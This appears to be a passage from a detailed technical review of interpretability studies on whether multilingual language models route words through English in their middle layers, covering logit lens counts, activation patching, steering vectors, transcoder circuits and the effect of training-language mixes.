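The post also mentions the token "sol", interpreted there as "sun". "Sol" is Spanish for "sun", but it is also the beginning of "soleil", so the token could be the start of the French answer.

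French grammar also limits which word can come next in this example. The prompt ends in "l'", a form of "the" that French uses only before a vowel sound. It fits "eau" but rules out "lac", "mer" ("sea") and "rivière" ("river"), whereas the English "the" fits all of them. If the middle layers held only English words, the model would have no basis for choosing a noun that fits "l'". It must keep information about which nouns fit somewhere, even if the decoded words don't show it.

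In a Dutch example, the model continued "Ze telen hun eigen" ("They grow their own"). The verb "kweken" ("grow") and a pronoun appeared in English first, but the conjunction "en" ("and") did not. "Growing" also appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", which Schut and colleagues take as a sign that the model may plan words ahead in English. This is not very convincing, because the early "growing" might have come from "telen" in the prompt, which also means "grow".

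### Counting words in 720 sentences

To see how common this was, the researchers had each model generate 720 sentences. They had built a dataset of prompts that leave many continuations open, such as "Il a vu un" ("He saw a"). Their procedure for each word that a model wrote was as follows:

1. Identify the word's part of speech with a language-analysis program.
2. Decode the hidden states with the logit lens and use an English dictionary to pick out English words.
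3. Give GPT-4o the original word, its context and the list of English words, and ask for the closest match with a grade from 1 to 5.
4. Count the word as routed through English if the grade is at least 4, which means a close synonym or an exact translation.

The researchers also checked 100 samples by hand. The worked examples in their instructions to GPT-4o show how strict the grading was. "Vessel" scores only 3 as a match for the Dutch "vaas" ("vase"), so it doesn't count. But "how" scores 4 for "waarop" ("on which") in a sentence about the way in which someone does something.

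These are the percentages of words that counted as routed through English, along with the number of main training languages that the researchers list for each model:

| Model | Training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72 | 67 | 72 | 71 | 70 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69 | 63 | 71 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51 | 57 | 58 | 55 | 55 |
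| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58 | 49 | 50 | 41 | 50 |

Models with more training languages had lower averages, but training languages don't fully explain the results. Dutch and Mandarin had lower rates than French and German, although only French and German are among Llama-3.1's main training languages. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a model relied on English more for languages it knew less well. Schut and colleagues suggest that smaller models may also route more words through English, but Aya-23-35B has half as many parameters as Llama-3.1-70B and a lower average.

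Part of speech made a large difference. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama-3.1-70B and Aya-23-35B, prepositions, conjunctions and determiners such as "the" seldom did. Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose words that carry meaning in a space close to English, but process grammatical words in the language of the prompt. They also base this on steering experiments, in which vectors made from English text worked best.

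The difference counts against the idea that a model composes an English sentence and then translates it, because that sentence would need English grammatical words too. It fits better with the idea that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. "Lake" names a concept, while "du" is mostly there because French grammar requires it.

Schut and colleagues state their conclusion about grammatical words for language models in general, but they report only for Llama and Aya that such words seldom appeared in English first. The overall rates suggest that the pattern is weaker in the other two models. If 40% of the words in the generated text were grammatical and all the rest appeared in English first, the overall rate would be 60%. Gemma's average was 70%, so some of its grammatical words would also have to appear in English first.

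### Problems with the count

Some words are spelled the same in English and another language, such as "water" in Dutch. When "water" appears in the middle layers before the model writes the Dutch word, nobody can tell whether it is English or Dutch. About a fifth of the target words in the dataset are the same in English and Dutch, and about as many are the same in English and French. The researchers' table of overlaps lists none for German, apparently because German capitalizes nouns, but the German target words include "Bus", "Film" and "Hand".

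Schut and colleagues marked in their charts the share of words that are spelled the same in English. Those words can't explain the overall result, because Mandarin shares no spellings with English and its rates still ranged from 41% to 71%.

The English dictionary also matches words that may not be English. Three of the five example lists in the GPT-4o instructions contain "van", which means a vehicle in English and "of" in Dutch.

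A more serious problem is that an English match can come from any layer. A word counts the same whether its English equivalent is the top prediction in one layer or in twenty. It counts even if the English word doesn't appear before the Dutch or French one.

Some decoded words belong to other parts of the sentence. In one GPT-4o example, a model is writing "vrienden" ("friends") in a Dutch sentence about a woman who spent the weekend with her friends. The list of English words includes "weekend" and "her", which correspond to earlier words. Some matches might therefore arise because a word fits the topic, even if the model isn't using it to choose the next word. To estimate how many, researchers could match each word against a list from a different position in the same sentence.

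### Are grammatical words really different?

Grammatical words are harder to match to English words than nouns are. "Du" corresponds to two English words, "of the", and many prepositions have no fixed equivalent. A low rate for these words could therefore be partly due to the grading.

Tokenization alone could make nouns appear in English more often than grammatical words. Short, common words such as "le" and "du" usually have their own tokens, while many nouns don't. Wendler and colleagues suggested that a model goes through English when it has no whole-word token for the answer.

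The tokenizer figures that Schut and colleagues give for their Mandarin target words don't support this, however:

| Model | Mandarin words with their own token | Words routed through English in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 50 of 64 | 71% |
| Aya-23-35B | 47 of 64 | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0 of 64 | 69% |

Gemma had whole tokens for most of these words and Mixtral had none, but their rates were nearly the same. The models differ in many other ways, so tokenization could still have an effect within a single model, but this result makes it unlikely to be the main cause of English in the middle layers.

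Qian and Scherrer used a different measure and found a strong English signal. They summed the logit lens probabilities of English grammatical words that don't occur in the other languages they tested. When the model translated from English into Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, the total rose from 1.2% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33.

This doesn't directly contradict Schut and colleagues, because the prompts included English text and the measure counts any English grammatical word, whether or not it translates the word that comes next. Qian and Scherrer see the rise as the same default English signal they found by copying hidden states between runs. English grammatical words can therefore be prominent in the middle layers without being steps in a word-for-word translation.

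### English compared with other languages

Schut and colleagues didn't count how often equivalents in a third language appeared, such as German words while a model was writing Dutch. Without that comparison, a rate of 55% shows that English equivalents are common, but not that they are more common than equivalents in other languages. If German equivalents appeared almost as often, the result would fit a shared space with no bias toward any language better than one biased toward English.

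*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* compares Llama-3.1-8B with Aya-23-8B, but on single-word tasks rather than running text. When Llama-3.1-8B translated from English into Chinese, English was the strongest language until the final layers, and few other languages appeared. In Aya-23-8B, several languages appeared between layers 20 and 27, including Japanese, which was neither the source nor the target but shares many characters with Chinese. English was still the strongest, but its presence is less surprising because it was the source language in this example.

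For running text, the best comparison is still the language-level measurement by Wu and colleagues, in which English came ahead of all other languages while the Llama models processed Chinese. The size of that lead is uncertain because the measurement depends on the logit lens. Bayazit and colleagues gave several models open-ended questions, decoded short continuations from the intermediate layers, and identified their language. The ordinary logit lens showed more English than either the tuned lens or a probe that compares hidden states directly without decoding them into words.

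## Changing hidden states by patching, steering and circuit tracing

A model doesn't necessarily use the words that the logit lens finds in its hidden states. The next layer has its own matrices, which may respond to different directions than the unembedding matrix does. A hidden state can therefore decode to "flower" even if no later layer responds to the part of it that favors "flower" over "花". The last layers would then only have to add enough of "花" to outweigh "flower".

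If researchers removed whatever makes a hidden state look English and the model was still just as likely to write "花", the English would not have contributed to the answer. Besides patching and steering, researchers have switched small components of hidden states on and off.

In all of these experiments, the altered state may be one that the model never produces by itself. A change in the output therefore shows what the later layers can do with that state, which may differ from what they normally do.

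### Copying a state from one translation into another

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find when a model determines the language of its answer and when it determines the meaning. The team included all four researchers behind the "fleur" experiment and used the same kind of translation prompt. They worked mainly with Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

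Each test needs two prompts. The source prompt supplies a hidden state, and the target prompt receives it. In the researchers' example, the source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and the target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt starts with five solved examples. The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the source prompt and save the hidden state of its last token after layer $j$.
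2. Run the target prompt up to layer $j$, and replace the hidden state of its last token with the saved one.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and read off the probabilities of "book" and "lemon" in Italian and in Chinese.
4. Repeat this for every layer.

If $S$ is the source prompt, $T$ is the target prompt, and "last" marks the last token of each, the replacement in step 2 is

$$h^{(j)}_{\text{last}}(T) \leftarrow h^{(j)}_{\text{last}}(S)$$

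Only one token's state changes. The later layers can still collect information from the rest of the target prompt, including the French word for "lemon". These are the results, averaged over 200 pairs of prompts:

| Layer of the swap | Most probable answer | Meaning comes from | Language comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬" ("lemon" in Chinese) | Target prompt | Target prompt |
| 12–16 | "limone" ("lemon" in Italian) | Target prompt | Source prompt |
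| 17–31 | "libro" ("book" in Italian) | Source prompt | Source prompt |

Swapping the last token's state in the first twelve layers makes no difference, because that state doesn't yet contain anything specific to the translation. From layer 12, the copied state encodes that the answer should be in Italian, but not yet the concept of a book. The later layers therefore take the concept from the French word in the target prompt and express it in Italian. From about layer 16, the copied state also contains the concept.

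The most interesting answer is "limone", because it is not the correct answer to either prompt. The model combined the language of one prompt with the meaning of the other, which would be hard to do if it stored language and meaning as a single unit.

This procedure never produced the Chinese word for "book", because the output language reaches the prompt's last token before the concept does. Dumas and colleagues therefore also patched the last token of the word to be translated, replacing its hidden state at layer $j$ and every later layer. This made the Chinese word for "book" very probable, as long as the replacement started no later than layer 15. After that, the prompt's last token had already collected the concept of a lemon. The researchers could thus change the language and the concept separately.

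The order of the two steps may depend on the task. In these prompts, the five solved examples reveal the output language before the model reaches the word to translate, so it makes sense that the language comes first. Dumas and colleagues mention parallel work by Fierro and colleagues, who found the opposite order when models recalled facts. Qian and Scherrer also found that the content came before the target language.

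### Averaging one concept over five languages

The swaps could work even if the model had no shared concepts. Perhaps the state for the German "Buch" contains a specifically German version of "book", and the model has learned to turn German concepts into Chinese ones. It would then need a separate procedure for each direction between every pair of languages, or 90 procedures for ten languages. With shared concepts it would need only ten, one for expressing concepts in each language.

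Dumas and colleagues distinguished these possibilities by averaging. Suppose that a word's hidden state is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language. The average over $k$ languages is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_{\text{book}} + z_{\text{language } i}\right) = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language } i}$$

Averaging leaves the concept intact and mixes only the language part. If each language had its own version of the concept, the average would mix five versions, and a procedure for translating from one particular language should work poorly on it.

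The researchers averaged the hidden states for "book" from prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian words, then replaced the state for the French "lemon" with this average. The model still gave the Chinese word for "book", with an even higher probability than when the state came from a single language. Averaging over different prompts for the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement. Five other models also did better with the average over languages, including Aya-23-8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual.

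The main experiment has a weakness because Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer. The average therefore included a state from the Chinese word itself, which could account for part of the high probability. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The researchers put averaged states from words in other languages into prompts that asked for a definition, and Llama-2-7B wrote the definitions in English. By an automatic measure of similarity to dictionary definitions, these were about as good as or better than the definitions it wrote when the prompt contained the word itself.

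These results rule out strictly separate processing, at least for common nouns such as "book". If the model kept Chinese and German concepts apart, it couldn't use an average of them so easily.

The experiment doesn't rule out the other three readings. A model that turned every word into English would also have five similar states for "book", and their average would still mean "book". The same is true of a model whose concepts lie closer to English, and of one whose concepts favor no language. Dumas and colleagues call the concepts "language-agnostic", but their experiment shows only that a concept works in much the same way whichever language it came from, and doesn't measure how close the concept lies to English.

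The words were also easy. Dumas and colleagues note that they didn't test concepts specific to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and connected to nature. Averaging over several languages wouldn't make much sense for such a word, and a model might well store it differently.

### Steering with vectors from different languages

Patching replaces everything in a hidden state. Steering only adds something to it:

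$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \gamma v_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer $l$, $v_l$ is the steering vector, and $\gamma$ is a positive number that sets its strength. To make a model write about love, for example, researchers can subtract the hidden state for "hate" from the one for "love":

$$v_l = h_l(\text{love}) - h_l(\text{hate})$$

If hidden states were exactly the sum of a concept part and a language part, the language part would cancel out in this subtraction. For Dutch words, the vector would be

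$$(z_{\text{love}} + z_{\text{Dutch}}) - (z_{\text{hate}} + z_{\text{Dutch}}) = z_{\text{love}} - z_{\text{hate}}$$

English words would give the same result. It would then make no difference which language the researchers used to build the vector.

Schut and colleagues found that it did make a difference. They chose 72 target words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics", and collected ten prompts and ten example sentences for each word in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They made a topic vector from the sentences in one language, using a general set of sentences in place of "hate" when a word had no obvious opposite. They used a second vector to push the model toward the desired output language. They counted a trial as a success if the model's sentence contained the target word and was coherent and not repetitive.

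Vectors made from English sentences generally worked best in all four models, even better than vectors made from the output language. For example, English sentences about animals tended to work better than Dutch ones for getting a model to mention animals in Dutch. Vectors for the same word in different languages were fairly similar, especially in the early middle layers, but part of the remaining difference depended on the language, so the language-specific part doesn't cancel out completely.

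Schut and colleagues count this as evidence against a universal space, but English vectors could also work better because they are more accurate. A vector made from ten sentences contains noise, because each sentence is about other things besides the target word. The noise in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of sentences, so if hidden states for Dutch were twice as noisy as those for English, it would take 40 Dutch sentences to match ten English ones. Such a difference is plausible in models that have seen far more English than Dutch, and it could give English an advantage even in a space that is no closer to English. Researchers could check this by adding sentences in the other languages until the vectors stop improving.

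Wu and colleagues found a smaller difference when they steered sentiment instead of topic. English vectors worked about as well as vectors made from the language of the text on 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese text openings.

The two teams measured success differently, which could explain much of this. Schut and colleagues required one particular word, so a sentence about a "creature" would fail if the target was "animal". The sentiment test only required the text to become more positive, which can happen in many ways, so a slightly inaccurate vector may be enough. That test could therefore miss a small English advantage that the exact-word test picks up. The languages also differed in part, since Schut and colleagues didn't test Spanish.

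But the design of the experiments can't explain why English vectors work at all on Dutch, Spanish and Chinese text. If models processed each language strictly separately, those vectors should have had little effect. The experiments also don't settle whether the space is closer to English. The tie in the sentiment experiment fits either a space that favors no language or one that slightly favors English. Schut and colleagues consider the two studies consistent because English did at least as well as the language of the text in both.

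### Mixing two versions of a fact

Schut and colleagues also mixed hidden states for the same fact in two languages. They started from the prompt "The capital of Canada is" and its Dutch translation, and combined the two hidden states in varying proportions:

$$h_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}}$$

The state is purely English at $\alpha = 0$, purely Dutch at $\alpha = 1$, and a blend in between. If both states contain the same representation of Ottawa, any blend should still lead to the right answer. Results across languages matched this prediction. Accuracy on a blend generally fell between the accuracies for the two languages, so mixing the states did no particular harm.

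This result agrees with the averaging experiment and extends it from translating words to recalling facts. The test is a little easier than it looks because many capitals have the same name in several languages. "Ottawa" is correct in both English and Dutch, so for such cities the two hidden states may encode the same spelling as well as the same fact.

The models also tended to answer in English when given a blend. Schut and colleagues take this as further evidence of an English-centric space. It could equally mean that the facts are not tied to any language and that the last layers default to English when the language is unclear. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to track the concept and the output language separately through the model.

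### Sparse features and cross-layer transcoders

Lindsey and colleagues did this with a method called a cross-layer transcoder. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A cross-layer transcoder is an extra network trained to imitate the model's neurons using a much larger set of sparse features, meaning that only a few are active at any time. Many of these features correspond to one recognizable concept. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can contribute to that layer and to later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers can draw a graph of which features strengthen or weaken which others, and trace a path, or circuit, from the prompt to the answer. Since the transcoder is an imperfect copy, the graph is only a hypothesis, which they test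 by altering the features in the original model, as they did with Texas and California.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku finds an opposite

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The circuits for the three prompts were very similar. Features for smallness and for the relation "opposite of" were active in all three languages, and together they activated features for saying a word that means "large". Other features, activated partly by the opening quotation mark, represented the language of the prompt and helped select the right word for "large" in that language.

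The researchers then swapped each of the three ingredients:

| Ingredient | Features swapped | Where | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Opposite of" for "synonym of" | Middle layers, last token | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Word | "Small" for "hot" | Early layers, at the word itself | An opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language | One language for another | First few layers, last token | An opposite of "small" in the new language |

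The new features for "synonym of" and "hot" came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. This comes close to the test the Dallas experiment left open, because changing an intermediate step in a French prompt changed the French answer accordingly. However, the step wasn't specifically English, since the same features served all three languages.

For the synonym swap, the researchers had to set the features unusually high, at six times their activation in the original synonym prompt, though the answer started to change at about four times in every language. Activations this high take the model outside its normal range, but the similar threshold suggests that the features play much the same role in each language.

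The circuits also differed across the three prompts. Of the 27 features the researchers labeled multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified graphs. The inserted operation and word always came from English, so the experiment doesn't show whether features from French prompts would have worked as well. Schut and colleagues made that comparison with steering vectors.

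To see whether the sharing extends beyond antonyms, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active in whole paragraphs and in their translations. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. Translations overlapped more than unrelated paragraphs did, and the overlap was greatest in the middle layers. It was also greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

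### English as the default output

English still had a special role in the antonym circuits. The multilingual features for saying "large" often had a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. To produce a French or Chinese word, the model relied more on additional features specific to that language.

The features that detect an English quotation mark worked mainly by suppressing other features, which would otherwise have suppressed the English word "large" and promoted its equivalents in other languages. They did little to promote "large" directly. An English prompt therefore mostly keeps the model from switching away from English.

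Lindsey and colleagues describe this as "a multilingual representation in which English is the default output". This account is similar to the idea that concepts lie nearer to English, but it places the English bias more precisely, in the connections between shared features and output words. It would also explain why the logit lens shows English in the middle layers. If a shared feature for "large" is active but the French features haven't yet taken effect, decoding the hidden state would give an English word.

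The language-specific features seem to act late. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* reports that altering a small set of features in the last layers changed the output language of the researchers' own models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the swap was made in the first few layers instead, but the features there only detect the language of the prompt, and the choice of a French or Chinese word comes later.

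The evidence on Claude 3.5 Haiku is detailed, but it comes from only one model and a few short prompts. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they selected cases in which their method worked.

### The same task in Llama's neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, repeated the antonym study on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using individual neurons instead of training a transcoder. They argue that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers assume, and that using them avoids the errors a transcoder introduces by copying the model imperfectly. In the Dallas task, the neurons they found fell into the same six groups as Claude's features, including a group for Texas. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model named the capitals of other states.

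For the antonyms, they wrote 54 prompts, covering nine languages and the words "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to each answer, then looked for neurons whose contributions reliably distinguished one language, one word or one attribute (such as temperature) from the rest. They found hundreds of neurons for languages and tens for words and attributes:

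| What the neurons distinguish | Where they are | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Language | All layers, with a peak in the last ones | A neuron in the last layer for writing Chinese |
| Word | Early and middle layers | A neuron in layer 16 for "hot" in any language |
| Attribute | Middle layers only | A neuron in layer 14 for temperature |

This matches the overall structure of Claude's circuits, with shared meanings in the middle and much of the language-specific processing at the end. Some of the language neurons were very specialized. One in the last layer accounted for about 24% of the output score in Hindi prompts and essentially none of it in the other languages.

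Arora and colleagues found a single neuron for naming state capitals that was active in every Dallas-type prompt, but they found no single neuron for the antonym relation and none that controls the output language by itself. The antonym relation might be spread over several neurons, or the model might handle it in a part that isn't made of neurons.

The match between neurons and languages is less certain than the layer pattern. With only six prompts per language and many neurons to sort, some matches may be coincidences. For example, the automatic description of one neuron matched to German mentions answers of "yes". Sorting neurons by language also can't show whether English is the default output in Llama, as it seems to be in Claude.

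### Similar features that aren't interchangeable

A feature that is active in two languages may not do the same thing in both. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) tested this on written reasoning instead of single words. Five small models attempted school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and the researchers kept only the problems that a model got right in all six languages.

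They broke the hidden states down into features with sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the hidden state itself. At each position, 128 features were active. They took the features that were active in two languages, replaced their values in one language with those from the other, and measured how much the model's next prediction changed.

Gemma-3-4B shared 87% to 96% of its active features between languages, while Llama-3.2-3B shared only 4% to 6%. The low figure for Llama doesn't necessarily mean it reasons separately in each language. The researchers matched positions by their distance from the end of the written solution, so the French and Chinese versions may have been at different steps.

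They then trained a second set of autoencoders to produce similar features for the same problem in every language. This made the features look more alike almost everywhere, but it made the swaps less disruptive in only some layers: all 25 tested in two Qwen models, 7 of 17 in Llama, and none of 16 in Gemma.

Bogdanov and Huang conclude that similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar function. This is a reason for caution about cosine similarity, which Wu and colleagues used to compare Chinese sentences with their translations. It doesn't directly refute that comparison, because the extra similarity came from training the autoencoders and not from the language models.

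### Word order comes before language

Cross-layer transcoders also leave out attention, the part of each layer that moves information from one token to another. In the French antonym circuit, the step from "opposite of" to "large" seems to depend on attention, so Lindsey and colleagues couldn't trace it fully.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) examines attention as part of a study of word order in translation. French usually puts an adjective after its noun, as in "voiture verte" ("green car"), while Dutch and English put it before. The study investigates whether a model determines word order separately from the language.

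They patched hidden states much as Dumas and colleagues did, but used sentences that break off just before the noun or adjective. In one example, the model is translating "I saw the green car" from English into French and has reached "J'ai vu la", so the next word should be "voiture". The copied state comes from a translation of "I saw the red chair" into Dutch, where the next word should be "rode" ("red"). In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed in three steps:

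| Layer of the swap | Predicted word | What comes from the Dutch prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 14 | "voiture" ("car" in French) | Nothing |
| From 14 | "verte" ("green" in French) | Word order |
| From 17 | "groene" ("green" in Dutch) | Word order and language |
| From 19 | "rode" ("red" in Dutch) | Word order, language and meaning |

The last two steps come in the same order as in the experiments by Dumas and colleagues. The new finding is "verte", which is French and describes the green car, but follows the Dutch word order of putting the adjective before the noun.

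The test covered three models and three kinds of word order, and the same sequence appeared in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was Llama 3 with the order of verbs and objects, where word order and language changed at the same layer.

The effect on word order alone was small. For nouns and adjectives in Llama 3, the probability of words like "verte" rose by at most 9 percentage points on average, compared with 55 points for words like "rode". The copied state may also contain something simpler than a grammar rule, such as the information that an adjective comes next.

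In Llama 3, much of the effect came from a single attention head, one of the parallel units that make up attention in a layer. To test whether this head responds to word order or to language, the researchers replaced its output during a translation into French with its average output during translations into other languages. The average from Vietnamese, which puts the noun before the adjective as French usually does, changed little. The average from German, which puts the adjective first, made the adjective more likely but didn't make German words more likely. These effects were small too, and they disappeared in Llama 3 when the original translation was from German.

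The study's clearest evidence about English came from the logit lens. When Llama 3 translated "the red apple" from German into French, its middle layers favored the English word "apple" over "red", because the noun comes before the adjective in French. When it translated the phrase from French into German, they favored "red" first. If the model had composed an English phrase and then translated it, "red" should have come first in both cases.

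This counts against a complete English draft, and *Separating Syntax from Language* concludes that English serves as a "conceptual anchor rather than a syntactic one". But a model that chose one English word at a time, already in the word order of the target language, would give the same readings.

One of the three models, mGPT, was trained on a balanced mix of languages. Its middle layers showed no sign of English, but the output language still changed before the meaning. The effect on word order alone was barely measurable, so it is uncertain whether mGPT has that step.

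## How the mix of training languages changes the internal language

mGPT was trained on a balanced mix of languages, and English doesn't appear in its middle layers. This suggests that English appears inside Llama because most of Llama's training text is English, not because of anything special about English. If so, the middle layers of a model trained mostly on Chinese should decode into Chinese, and those of a model with no dominant language shouldn't decode into any one language.

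Most of the evidence comes from released models, which also differ in size, tokenizer and the quality of their training text. Two groups have trained small models that are nearly identical except for their training languages.

### A Chinese model and a balanced one

Wu and colleagues tested both predictions with the measure they had used on the Llama models. It weights the language percentages of each token $t$ by the token's logit lens probability $P(t \mid h)$ for a hidden state $h$:

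$$P(\text{language} \mid h) = \sum_t P(\text{language} \mid t)\, P(t \mid h)$$

Suppose the lens gives 70% probability to a token that occurs only in English, and 30% to a token that counts as 80% English and 20% French. The hidden state then counts as 94% English (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8). Averaging over the 10,000 Wikipedia sentences gives one distribution over languages for each layer.

Wu and colleagues calculated these percentages by assuming that all languages are equally common. If they had used each language's share of the training text instead, the dominant language would have scored higher, and the result would have been partly circular.

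When Baichuan-2, a Chinese model, processed English sentences, its middle layers were closer to Chinese, and only the last layers were closer to English. This is the Llama pattern with the languages reversed, so the language that the logit lens shows in the middle layers isn't always English.

In BLOOM, no language clearly led in the middle layers, and at some layers the top language was neither English nor Chinese. Translations still had similar hidden states, so BLOOM might have a shared space that favors no language. The similarity of translations is good evidence of a shared space because it doesn't depend on the logit lens. The evidence that this space favors no language is much weaker, since it comes from the lens, which works badly on BLOOM and mostly returned meaningless symbols.

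*LinguaMap* later compared two models on multiple-choice questions in Spanish, French, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. The newer Qwen-3-32B leaned toward English in its early and middle layers, while a 7-billion-parameter BLOOM showed no such bias. However, BLOOM solved fewer than 1% of the school maths problems in the same study, compared with 67% for Qwen-3 when the whole prompt was in one language. BLOOM's balanced training may explain why it showed no bias toward English, but BLOOM may also do little of the processing that produces English in a stronger model.

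### Adding Japanese to an English-dominant model

*Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp, using versions that each have 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Swallow is Llama-2 with further training, mostly on Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

| Training | English | Japanese | Other | Tokens |
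|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% | 0.1% | 10.2% | 2,000 billion |
| Swallow, after Llama-2's training | 10% | 90% | 0% | 100 billion |
| LLM-jp | 50% | 50% | 0% | 300 billion |

Across both stages of training, Swallow's data was still about 86% English and only 4% Japanese. The model is therefore also a test of whether the overall proportions matter more than the data used last.

The researchers collected 166 words in Japanese, Chinese, English and French, and used the same kinds of prompt as Wendler and colleagues: translation, repetition and filling in a blank. Many of the words take up several tokens. To get the probability of a whole word at some layer, the researchers decoded the probability $p_1$ of its first token, gave the model that token as input, decoded the probability $p_2$ of the second, and so on. They then multiplied the results:

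$$P(\text{word}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

They compared the English word, the Japanese word and the correct answer at each layer. These are the languages that appeared in the middle layers, depending on the language of the answer:

| Model | Japanese answer | French answer | Chinese answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English | English | English |
| Swallow | English and Japanese | Both, English higher | Both, English higher |
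| LLM-jp | Mainly Japanese | English above Japanese | Japanese above English |

The results for Japanese answers are less informative than they look. When LLM-jp fills a blank in a Japanese sentence, the input and output are both in Japanese, so we would expect to find Japanese in the intermediate layers even if the model processed each language separately.

French and Chinese answers avoid this problem, because neither language was part of LLM-jp's listed training mix. LLM-jp went through English for French answers and through Japanese for Chinese answers, in each case the more closely related of its two main languages. It did so even on the repetition and fill-in prompts, which were entirely in French or Chinese. LLM-jp therefore doesn't have a single fixed pivot language.

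The one exception in Swallow's results was translation between French and Chinese, where the Japanese word was more probable for French answers than for Chinese ones. The researchers suggest that Swallow's training text may have contained French–Chinese word pairs, but they couldn't check this.

Japanese and Chinese share characters, which also complicates the result for Chinese answers. The researchers chose words that are written differently in the two languages, but the difference can be small. "Principle" is "原則" in Japanese and "原则" in Chinese, with the same first character. If a tokenizer splits these words into characters, $p_1$ is the same for both, so a model that is about to write the Chinese word also raises the score of the Japanese word, but not of the English one. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), which studies models that write out their reasoning in Japanese,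 reports only whether decoded tokens are English, because it couldn't reliably separate Japanese from Chinese. Many of the tokens it decoded from Qwen-3 and a Swallow model looked Chinese.

Zhong and colleagues also examined how Swallow gets from English to Japanese. They took 30 pairs of English and Japanese synonyms and calculated how the hidden state changed between layer 26, where the English word usually ranked first, and layer 40. When they added the average change to a state from layer 26, the Japanese word immediately ranked first. The average was large in only a few of the 5,120 dimensions. Swallow thus changes language in a similar way for different words, which fits the results of Dumas and colleagues, who could change a word's language without changing its meaning.

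Further training doesn't always have such a visible effect on the middle layers. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) compares Korean versions of a Qwen model that differ in their training data. On one set of questions, the version trained on mixed data gave Korean tokens more probability in the late layers than the other versions did, but the versions didn't clearly differ in the middle layers.

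### More languages, and questions about "our country"

The published version of the study, *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), covers more languages. For each of four target languages (Japanese, Chinese, French and Arabic), it paired a further-trained model with one trained from scratch on a mix of languages. On fill-in prompts, most of the further-trained models still relied mainly on English, although the target language also appeared. The models trained from scratch relied mainly on the target language.

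The exact proportions of the training languages didn't seem to decide which language a model used internally. Jais, an Arabic model trained from scratch, learned from 59% English and 29% Arabic, but the researchers include it among the models that relied mainly on the language they specialized in, which for Jais is Arabic. Claire-Mistral, an English-dominant model further trained only on French, showed little French in its middle layers when translating. The French results are uncertain because some of the English words in the test also exist in French. The Arabic words are GPT-4 translations that the researchers could not fully check.

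Zhong and colleagues classify Baichuan-2, the Chinese model trained from scratch, as balanced, while Wu and colleagues call it Chinese-dominant. Its developers haven't disclosed how much English and Chinese they trained it on. The reversal that Wu and colleagues found therefore shows that Chinese can take the place of English, but it doesn't show that Chinese had to make up most of the training text for this to happen.

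The newer study also found that the decoded language can change more than once within a single translation. In the LLM-jp and Baichuan-2 models, a language similar to the source tended to rise in probability first, followed by one similar to the target, and then the target itself. When LLM-jp translated the French "préparation" into Chinese, for example, the Japanese "準備" appeared before the Chinese "准备". The researchers call this sequence a "Probabilistic Cascade", and a single label such as "thinks in Japanese" would not capture it.

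The training mix can affect the decoded answer as well as its language. In one example from the 2024 study, the models received a Japanese prompt asking for the month when the Japanese school year starts, which is April. Llama-2's middle layers favored September, when American schools start, and April appeared only in the later layers. September appeared at a single layer in Swallow and at none in LLM-jp.

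The 2025 version tested this with 49 questions, such as which mountain is the highest in "our country". The researchers asked each model about the United States and Japan by name to get two reference answers, then asked about "our country" and tracked both answers through the layers. When the question was in Japanese, Llama-2 favored the American answer in most of the middle layers, while the two Japanese models favored the Japanese answer from earlier layers onward. When the question was in English, all three models favored the American answer.

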